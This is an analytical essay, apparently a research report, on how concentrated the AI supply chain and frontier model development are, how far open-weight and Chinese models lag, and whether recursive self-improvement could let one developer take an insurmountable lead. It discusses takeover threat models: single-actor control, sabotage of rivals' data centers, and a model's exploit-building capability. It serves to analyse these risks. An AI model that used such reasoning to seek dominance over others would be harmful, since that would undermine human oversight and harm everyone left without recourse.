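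A developer needs something from every layer, so plenty of choice in one layer does not make up for a lack of it in another. The average of these figures, which is equivalent to two or three competitors, is therefore a misleading measure of the AI industry. Suppose ten equal developers all depend on one foundry, which can stop all of them by refusing to supply them. The index is 1,000 for the developers and 10,000 for the foundry, an average of 5,500. Now suppose there are two equal developers and two equal foundries, and either foundry could supply both developers. No single company can stop another developer in this industry, yet the average is 5,000, almost the same as in the first.

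The same dependence makes the processor layer less competitive than it looks. An earthquake or a blockade that closed TSMC's plants in Taiwan would interrupt the supply of chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon at once, so in that kind of event they are closer to one supplier than to four. TSMC's American plants reduce this risk somewhat, but most of its advanced production is still in Taiwan.

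The bottleneck also shifts between layers. Packaging, memory and silicon have each been the main worry within about three years. Someone who counted suppliers only at the scarcest layer in 2025 would have found three memory companies and missed TSMC.

### China's partly separate chain

China has companies at every layer. Huawei designs AI processors, SMIC makes them, CXMT makes memory, and Chinese cloud companies run the data centers. This matters to the count because some of these companies would keep operating if American, Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean suppliers all refused to serve Chinese customers. Only the United States comes close to having such a complete set, and it has no maker of EUV machines.

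The chain is small, however. Huawei's 132,000 H100 equivalents were 2.9% of the five designers' total in late 2025 and less than one twentieth of Nvidia's output. SMIC's revenue grew 20% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce, but much of that came from chips for computers, storage and networking equipment. Without EUV, SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

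Memory may be the tightest constraint. Chinese companies bought high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from abroad until the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and they stocked up before the restrictions took effect. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung alone shipped them 7 million stacks that month, worth about $1.4 billion. That would have been enough for about 875,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, which use eight stacks each. Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend on what CXMT and other Chinese companies can make, unless it finds a way around the controls.

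China's supply chain also depends partly on foreign companies. SMIC's older lithography machines come largely from ASML, which can withhold parts and service. Some of Huawei's processors contain silicon made by TSMC. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of the main chips for Huawei's Ascend 910B after front companies placed the orders. Chinese developers also use Nvidia processors that they bought legally or rent in data centers abroad. Epoch AI's figures for Chinese ownership leave out smuggled chips, so they understate what the country has.

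TSMC alone could cut off nearly all new AI processors for American developers, but cutting off the whole world would require SMIC to refuse as well. The two companies answer to governments that are very unlikely to agree to do this. As long as SMIC and Huawei keep producing chips, no supplier outside China can give a single Western developer a worldwide monopoly on AI by cutting off its rivals, though it might leave that developer with far more computing power than any Chinese rival.

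### Companies that invest in their customers and competitors

Many AI firms own parts of one another, but the index treats firms with different names as independent. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the company reorganized in October 2025. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which rents their data centers, uses their processors and competes with Google's models. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. In October 2025 AMD gave its customer OpenAI the right to acquire up to about 10% of AMD as OpenAI bought its chips.

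If such ties made companies act together, the market would be more concentrated than their separate shares indicate. Five equal firms give an index of 2,000. If two of them acted as one, the shares would be 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, and the index would rise to 2,800. A minority stake normally has a weaker effect. Google gains when Anthropic does well, so it has less reason to take all of Anthropic's customers, but it still gains more from a customer of its own.

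Control over the machines may matter more than shares do. When a cloud company offers a developer's model on its platform, the developer may be unable to direct the processors that run it or switch them to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calculates that counting this computing power differently could change the estimate of what OpenAI or Anthropic uses by 10% to 25%. Under these contracts, Anthropic has paid for the processors and counted all the sales as its own revenue, while OpenAI, before 2026, counted 20% of the sales and did not pay for the processors.

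Outside investors also own part of the hardware. Some of xAI's data centers have had joint owners, and Meta's planned Hyperion data center will too. Lenders may hold the equipment as collateral, in which case a developer in financial trouble could lose its computing power to a creditor with no interest in AI policy.

Customers have long invested in their suppliers without taking them over. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought a combined 23% of ASML to help pay for the development of EUV, and ASML later sold the machines to all three. Large customers have now reportedly offered to finance new production lines for SK Hynix, including the EUV machines the lines would need. Such deals add capacity, which helps everybody in a shortage. But a customer that pays for a production line will usually want first claim on its output, and a smaller developer that can't afford such an offer would have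 to wait.

These investments also leave most developers with several rival backers. Microsoft invests in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic can move work between chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. This makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier than a developer that has only one, but it offers little protection against pressure on all of its suppliers at once. Thompson noted in Stratechery that Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which host Anthropic's models, all have contracts with the Department of War.

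### Denying AI and possessing it

Patel's premise about every layer is false today for lithography and the most advanced fabrication, and it may stay false for a decade or more. His conclusion that more than one entity will be able to build the dangerous systems can still be true. ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines, but it is not a single actor in his sense because it has no chip plants, large stock of AI processors or frontier model. If it stopped selling the machines, it could eventually prevent others from building more powerful AI, but this would bring it no closer to having such AI itself.

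An actor can deny AI to others by controlling a single layer that they cannot replace, but to possess AI it needs a working supply from all six layers. Among companies, Google comes closest to supplying itself, since it designs processors, owns data centers and develops models. But it relies on TSMC for fabrication and on the memory makers for HBM, both of which rely on ASML. ASML would in turn have to stop production without Zeiss's mirrors. These companies all depend on one another, so each can harm the others.

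A bottleneck supplier could still help create a single actor by selling to only one customer. The cost of the parts would not be prohibitive. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together spent $52 billion on silicon, memory and packaging for their AI chips in 2025, while the industry's yearly investment was approaching $1 trillion by 2026. But exclusive rights would cost far more than the parts, because rivals would bid very high to avoid being shut out. TSMC would also depend entirely on its only AI customer, and antitrust authorities in several countries would have an obvious case. More than one developer can build frontier AI partly because ASML and TSMC have good commercial reasons to sell to many buyers. If those reasons disappeared, or a government overrode them, having many model developers would not prevent single-actor control.

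A developer that lost its supply of new chips would fall behind gradually. Epoch AI finds that the AI computing power added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, and old chips stayed in service, the world's total would also grow about 2.5-fold a year. A developer that had 10% of the total and received nothing more would have 4% after one year and 1.6% after two. It could keep running its existing models, and better algorithms might make up for part of the loss. If supply stopped for everyone, all developers would keep the computing power they had, and the one with the most would keep its lead.

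A government can deny AI to others without supplying any part of it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state could sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI by hacking the project or, in the extreme, attacking its data centers. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter such attempts, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear war, and call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Thompson similarly fears that China might destroy TSMC if China could not have advanced AI itself. A missile can close a chip plant in minutes, but a government that captured one could not be sure of running it, because the plant needs its engineers and a constant supply of foreign parts, chemicals and software.

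Sabotage is less selective than a supplier's refusal to sell. A supplier can cut off one customer and keep serving the rest, but an attack on TSMC would hurt every American processor designer and, through phones and computers, most of the world economy, including China's. The attacker also has to find the right target in time. Hendrycks and his coauthors compare AI chips to uranium, because whoever controls either can limit what others build. They want the United States to make more of its advanced chips at home so that it depends less on Taiwan.

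In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes combining denial and possession. Democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and withhold both from adversaries, and the coalition would admit other countries as they met its standards. He credits U.S. export controls with much of the U.S. lead in AI. A coalition that included the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States would have leading companies at all six layers, which no single country has today.

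## How many developers are at the frontier, and how far behind the rest are

Patel's argument depends more on models than on any other layer, because the robot armies and superhuman hackers he fears would run on them. A developer stops being a single actor once another developer has an equally good model, even if both get their chips from TSMC. Three companies make the strongest models on sale to the public in December 2026: Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4). Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, also counts three American leaders, and contrasts them with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers.

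Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were very close early in the year. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, both released on February 5, scored 155.3 and 155.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released two weeks later, scored 156.6. The margin of error on each score was wide enough to include the other two.

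Developers differ more in sales than in test scores. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly" and puts Anthropic's annualized revenue, meaning recent sales projected over a full year, above $65 billion in August. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, covers Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and gives its 2025 revenue as $105 million. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, but if it doubled again, Anthropic's would still be about 300 times as large.

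Market shares are harder to find. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that in 2025 businesses spent 40% of their language model budgets with Anthropic, 27% with OpenAI and 21% with Google. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for these shares is between 2,770 and 2,914, depending on how other developers divided the remaining 12%. A market of about three and a half equal firms would have the same index, so the model layer was less concentrated than memory or processors but more concentrated than data centers. But the estimate is a year old and leaves out consumers, among whom OpenAI's ChatGPT has long led.

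### What a lag measures

A lag is the time between a leader reaching a score and a follower matching it. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and it scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. The frontier therefore passed 151.6 between those two releases, so Kimi's lag is between 5 and 8.5 months.

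One can also estimate the lag by converting the difference in scores into time. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came out. On the day of its release, Kimi K2.6 was six points behind the best OpenAI model, or about five months at that pace. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which left Kimi K2.6 almost seven months behind.

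The estimated lag can depend heavily on how it is measured. Epoch AI reports that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and by 8 points. But 8 points is about seven months of progress at the usual pace, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain that much between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Counting by dates tends to give shorter lags because models improve in jumps. The lag is counted from the release of the first model to pass the follower's score, which may be later than when a steadily improving frontier would have passed it.

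CAISI uses a statistical method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On its scale, a model rated 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model has an even chance, the stronger one succeeds about 91% of the time.

But no method can make up for poor tests. The table gives some of CAISI's results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, and for two closed models released in April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public.

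| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Fixing reported bugs in public code (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Building attacks on a browser component (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive) | 39.3% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

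GLM-5.2 scores about as well as the leading models on the mathematics test, but good models all score near the maximum, so the test can no longer separate them. The gap is much wider on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, so developers cannot have trained on its questions. Z.ai had placed its model between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on its own test CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

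A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on tests whose questions are private and only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers also choose which results to advertise. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for its model Kimi K3 in July, the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

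Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, lets a follower reproduce some of what the leader paid to discover. A short lag that depends on distillation would last only as long as the leader kept selling access to its best model. Observers disagree about how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists a crackdown on distillation, along with export controls, among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that distillation does not explain how Chinese developers keep up. If that is right, American companies could do little to lengthen the lag by guarding their models' answers.

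### Patel's twelve months

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel predicted that by late 2027, or certainly by 2028, even open-source models would match the frontier of 12 months earlier. He was explaining why a few companies' refusal to assist mass surveillance could not prevent it for long. His prediction is about the slowest followers, so a company with a closed model should be less than 12 months behind.

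There are now several estimates to compare it with. On December 3, Raschka (2026) published *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which counts how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. Two other estimates cover only hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made one in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports the other, which Epoch AI published in October.

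| Follower | Type | Lag | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Spark | American, closed | About 2 months | General | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese, open-weight | About 8 months | General | CAISI |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Chinese, open-weight | About 6 months | General | CAISI |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Chinese, open-weight | 4 to 7 months | Hacking | UK AISI |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Chinese, open-weight | 6 to 7 months | Hacking | Barry |
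| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Chinese, open-weight | 93 days | General | Raschka |
| Amazon's Ergo | American, open-weight | 177 days | General | Raschka |

All of these lags are shorter than 12 months, even the longest, the LessWrong post's estimate of 8 to 10 months on private tests. Patel's prediction has therefore come true early, at least for released models.

Rivals with closed models have the shortest lag. Meta released Muse Spark on April 8 with a score of 155.1, which Anthropic and OpenAI had first passed on February 5. The margin of error is large enough that Muse Spark could have been anywhere from about five months behind to ahead of every other model. xAI was similarly close in July 2025, when its Grok 4 scored about the same as a model OpenAI had released in April. Neither result is recent enough to show where Meta or xAI stands in December 2026.

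Estimates of China's lag are largely the same as those for open-weight models, because China's strongest developers publish their models' weights. Alibaba sells some models without publishing their weights, but these do not seem to be closer to the frontier. Its Qwen 3.6 Plus, released at the end of March, scored slightly below GPT-5, which was almost eight months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind in CAISI's general tests but only five months behind in UK AISI's short hacking tasks, so a country's lag depends partly on which skills are tested.

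The lead among Chinese developers also keeps shifting. CAISI found in November 2025 that Moonshot had the country's most capable model. Z.ai probably had the best open-weight model in June 2026, Moonshot overtook it on hacking in July, and Z.ai responded by releasing GLM-5.3 in August. An American company that wanted to stay ahead of China would have to stay ahead of all these developers, so buying or sabotaging one of them would not help much.

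American companies publish weights too, but their open models have been weaker. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored 9 points lower than GPT-5, released two days later. A customer who wants the best model that no supplier can withdraw must therefore usually choose a Chinese one.

Estimates disagree on whether open-weight models are catching up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025. But it tested only a few models, and its July estimate did not include any open-weight model released after Mythos and GPT-5.5 had time to influence competitors.

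A developer that stays six months behind the leader can do only what the leader could do six months earlier, so it never matches the leader's current capabilities. The main support for Patel's step 3, that more than one entity will be able to build the dangerous systems, is therefore that a few closed developers are within weeks or a couple of months of one another. The open-weight developers make it much less likely that any particular capability will remain exclusive for a year.

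### Customers of Chinese open-weight models

Businesses often do not need the best model. The Republican chairs of two US House committees reported on November 20, 2026, that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customize. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work.

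The difference in price can be very large. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. Cloutier and colleagues think that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business. They report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. That is twice the volume OpenAI sold to software developers at the end of March. The comparison favors open models because the Fireworks figure is more recent and the OpenAI figure excludes ChatGPT.

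These customers have a real alternative to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for ordinary work, which limits the prices and terms the three can impose. Z.ai and Moonshot cannot take back the models they have published, but they could stop publishing new ones. Z.ai has already shown some caution. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company at first let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments.

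### Mythos, a nearly exclusive capability

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, 2026, is the closest any company has publicly come to sole possession of the superhuman hackers in Patel's argument. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a program or input that uses the flaw to do something the computer's owner has not allowed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses the two skills separately and finds that Mythos made a clear leap only in building exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

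The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in free use of its models for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

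UK AISI gave the model a harder test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The simulation was easier than most real attacks because the model already had access to the network and nobody was defending it.

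Anthropic chose who could use Mythos. The first group included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organizations from over 15 countries would join once they met Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic gave the model to Google, a direct competitor, for defensive use because it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

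OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and some commentators concluded that the two models were equals. They cited scores of 71% for GPT-5.5 and 69% for Mythos on UK AISI's expert-level tasks. In April, however, UK AISI itself had reported 73% for Mythos. The two Mythos figures are four percentage points apart, twice the gap between the models in the cited scores, so the comparison cannot show which model was better.

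Epoch AI explains much of the confusion. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Several of the tests were also nearly saturated. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version of Mythos finished the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Mythos also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. CAISI's results are more mixed, with Mythos well ahead at building exploits and GPT-5.5 slightly ahead on hacking puzzles. So OpenAI was a close second within weeks, but had not fully caught up.

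By the summer, Mythos was no longer exceptional on the simulated network. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four publicly released closed models had solved it, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 was one of the four, but others may have been later Anthropic models. Kimi K3, whose developer was about to publish the weights, solved it once in 10 attempts. But on 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never built an exploit that let an attacker run arbitrary code, while the best models did so for about 20.

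GLM-5.3 got closer in August. By Z.ai's own figures, it beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the CyberGym benchmark, which Epoch AI had already judged to be essentially saturated, but trailed both on ExploitBench. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag, counted back from the model's announcement, puts it level with the closed frontier of January or February, before Mythos. By that measure, no open-weight model had matched Mythos by mid-October, more than six months after Anthropic announced it.

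But a model can be dangerous without matching the leader. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could work backward from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

Mythos therefore supports Patel's expectation that a lead in hacking will not last, at least against other large developers. But even a short lead can be dangerous. Anthropic was clearly ahead at building exploits for some weeks, possibly a few months, and used the time to have flaws repaired. A company with worse intentions could have used that time to break into banks and ministries, and a rival's release in the summer would not have undone the damage.

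### Matching proofs from unreleased models

These lags compare models that developers have released or let outsiders test. Models that companies keep private are harder to judge, but two mathematical results from the fall of 2026 provide some evidence.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of short logical conditions can all be true together. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI released a refutation on October 26. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

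The companies matched each other again on November 23. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. The result implies that the permanent, a quantity computed from a table of numbers, cannot be calculated with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications, although the determinant, a very similar quantity, can. The question had been open since the late 1970s. Both companies supplied computer-checked versions of their proofs.

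Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal systems were very probably close in advanced mathematics. The two companies solved the same pair of decades-old problems within days of each other, which would be very unlikely if one were far ahead. The publication dates exaggerate how close they were, because a company can hold a finished proof until it hears that a rival is about to publish. Anthropic had its algorithm for ten days before OpenAI's announcement. A competitor can also solve a problem more easily once it knows that someone else has, because it knows that the effort is worthwhile and, if the result was a refutation, which side to try to prove.

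The proofs are much weaker evidence about Google, Meta or the Chinese developers. A company that did not publish a proof may have tried and failed, but it may also have been working on something else or have lacked spare processors. Nobody announces failed attempts, so Moonshot could be two months behind or two years behind. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check by computer, which makes it easier to train models to do it, so two developers that are level in mathematics could still be far apart in designing weapons or running a factory.

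Unreleased models can also make the measured lags misleading. If a leader keeps a model for *a* months before releasing it, and a follower keeps a model of the same ability for *b* months, the real lag is the measured lag plus *a* minus *b*. Anthropic had Mythos by early April at the latest but did not sell the public a version with stricter safeguards, Fable 5, until June. A follower that matched Fable 5 four months after its release, and published its own model immediately, would have been at least six months behind. If two closed developers hold their models back for equally long, the delays cancel out and the measured lag is about right.

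## Whether a lead could become insurmountable

In 2026 the leading developers matched one another's advances within weeks or a few months, but people still directed most of their research. If AI takes over that work, progress could speed up so much that a three-month lead would matter far more than it does now. Today's number of leading developers is therefore not a reliable guide to the number in 2028. A lead is insurmountable if it gives the leader enough time to stop the others from catching up, which depends largely on what the leader can do in that time.

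### How AI speeds up AI research

Most AI research is done on computers. A researcher thinks of a change to the training method, writes the code, tries it on a small model and studies the results. If the change helps, the company uses it in its next large model. As models improve, they can do more of these steps themselves, which helps produce a better model that does the research even faster. Researchers call this cycle recursive self-improvement. If each round went faster than the last, until years of progress took only months, the result would be an intelligence explosion.

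MacAskill gives a reason to expect a fairly sudden change. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the mental work AI can do has been growing more than 500 times as fast. In early 2025, the computing power used to train the best models was growing about 4.5-fold a year. Better training algorithms contributed roughly another threefold a year, as did improvements made after the main training, such as teaching models to use tools. Suppose AI does 1% as much research as humans do and its output grows tenfold a year. Few people would notice in the first year, but AI would match human output after two years and do ten times as much after three.

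Much of this growth came from buying processors, which a rival with enough money can also do. A lead widens by itself only if a developer's existing capability speeds up its further progress enough.

### A model of a leader and a follower

Let C be a developer's AI capability, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dC/dt = kC^p

where k is a constant and p measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. A follower traces the same path L months later. Its lag is always L months, but the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's depends on p:

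- If p is below 1, percentage growth slows down and the ratio falls toward 1.
- If p equals 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays at e^(kL). For example, if capability doubles every six months and the lag is three months, the leader is always about 1.41 times as capable.
- If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the ratio grows without limit.

With p = 2 and k = 1, one solution for the leader's capability is C = 1/(T − t), where T is the month at which the formula gives an infinite result. A follower L months behind has 1/(T − t + L), so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 1 + L/(T − t). If T is 24 months and L is 3, the leader's capability doubles after 12 months, again after 6 more, and again after 3 more. The table compares this case with two others with the same lag and starting ratio.

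| Month | Ratio if p = ½ | Ratio if p = 1 | Ratio if p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 12 | 1.10 | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| 21 | 1.09 | 1.125 | 2 |
| 23 | 1.08 | 1.125 | 4 |

In the last column, the follower reaches every level exactly three months after the leader. An observer who tracked only this lag would see no change in two years, even though the leader went from being an eighth more capable than the follower to four times as capable.

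The model leaves out limits on growth. Nothing real becomes infinite, and once the leader reached some limit, the follower would catch up three months later unless the leader had already stopped the follower. The model also assumes that both developers have the same k, that there is no shortage of processors, and that the follower cannot copy anything.

Another problem is that p depends on how C is measured. Exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the same history can have p = 1 on one scale and p = 0 on another. The ratio is most meaningful if C measures something the owner can use, such as the amount of research its AI does in a month. Even then, a ratio of four does not establish that the leader could disarm anyone.

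### How much research AI does now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives unusually detailed figures about the company's own research. It reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026) also reports the 26% figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

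On Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, "leads" means that AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how people carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it with full autonomy. The ratings may be too generous because Anthropic had its own product grade itself, but the rise since February is too large for lenient grading alone to explain.

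The share of work that AI leads also differs from the speedup. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. Thomas Kwa, of the nonprofit evaluator METR, has tried to infer the speedup from Anthropic's code output, and his estimate depends on how much other work limits researchers' output. If they used to spend half their time on other work, and every project needs both coding and other work in fixed proportion, even writing code instantly could only double their output.

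To estimate the speedup more directly, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

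The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence. The company had told the public in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate but gave readers little idea of how close the figure was to two.

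Choosing what to investigate may be harder to automate than writing code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude picked the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

A twofold speedup could be the early stage of an explosion with p above 1, or the result of a single large boost from AI after which the pace of research levels off. Telling these apart would require measuring the pace again to see whether it was still rising. The acceleration also extends beyond one company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer and that self-improvement was starting across the industry. If every developer speeds up equally, lags in months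 may stay the same while each month represents more progress.

### Forethought's case for an explosion

Forethought, the research group behind *AI-Enabled Coups*, has worked out the argument in most detail. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the number of processors stayed fixed. They asked how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If the number is above one, each improvement supplies enough extra AI labor to make the next one arrive sooner, which corresponds to p above 1. They thought the number was probably above one, based on past progress in algorithms, but the estimates varied widely. Later that year Davidson and Tom Houlden put the chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one at about 60%, and the chance of more than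 ten years at about 20%.

Forethought also describes slower loops in which AI improves chip designs or builds more chip factories. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone could happen inside one company, but once progress required new factories, the leader would depend on foreign suppliers. Other countries would then have more time to react and more bargaining power.

Critics mainly dispute the assumption that progress can continue with a fixed number of processors. A company with a million AI researchers still has to run experiments, and most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for processors. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in 2025 with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their basic estimate, researchers could replace computing power fairly easily, so an intelligence explosion was possible. When they assumed that useful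 experiments must grow along with the largest models, researchers could hardly replace computing power, and its supply limited progress. Because the result depends on this assumption, the historical data do not settle the matter.

Davidson extended the argument from companies to countries in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* He argued that a country leading in AI might come to produce more than all the others combined without attacking anyone. Countries that grow exponentially at the same rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth accelerates as an economy gets bigger or more advanced, an early lead widens.

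The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output. If its economy grew by 30% a year and the rest of the world's by 3%, it would overtake all other countries combined in just under five years. But if the others also reached 30% growth after three years, the American share would stop rising at about 40%. A country could therefore outgrow the rest only if the others adopted the technology slowly or growth kept accelerating.

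Britain industrialized first, but its lead did not last. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, its share of world output rose from about 3% in 1700 to 9% in 1870, then fell as Germany and the United States industrialized. Its methods spread abroad as British engineers emigrated and foreigners bought British machines. Someone who expects AI to be different has to explain why the leader could keep its methods at home for longer than Britain did, or why it would need to keep them for only a few years. A few years might be enough because software can spread through a country's existing computers much faster than railways could spread across a continent.

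The leader would also need other countries' minerals, machines and customers. It could pay for the minerals and machines by selling AI services without handing over the models, and might capture most of the gains from this trade. But suppliers could demand access to the models as part of the price, and a company like ASML would be in a strong position to do so.

### What widens a lead and what closes it

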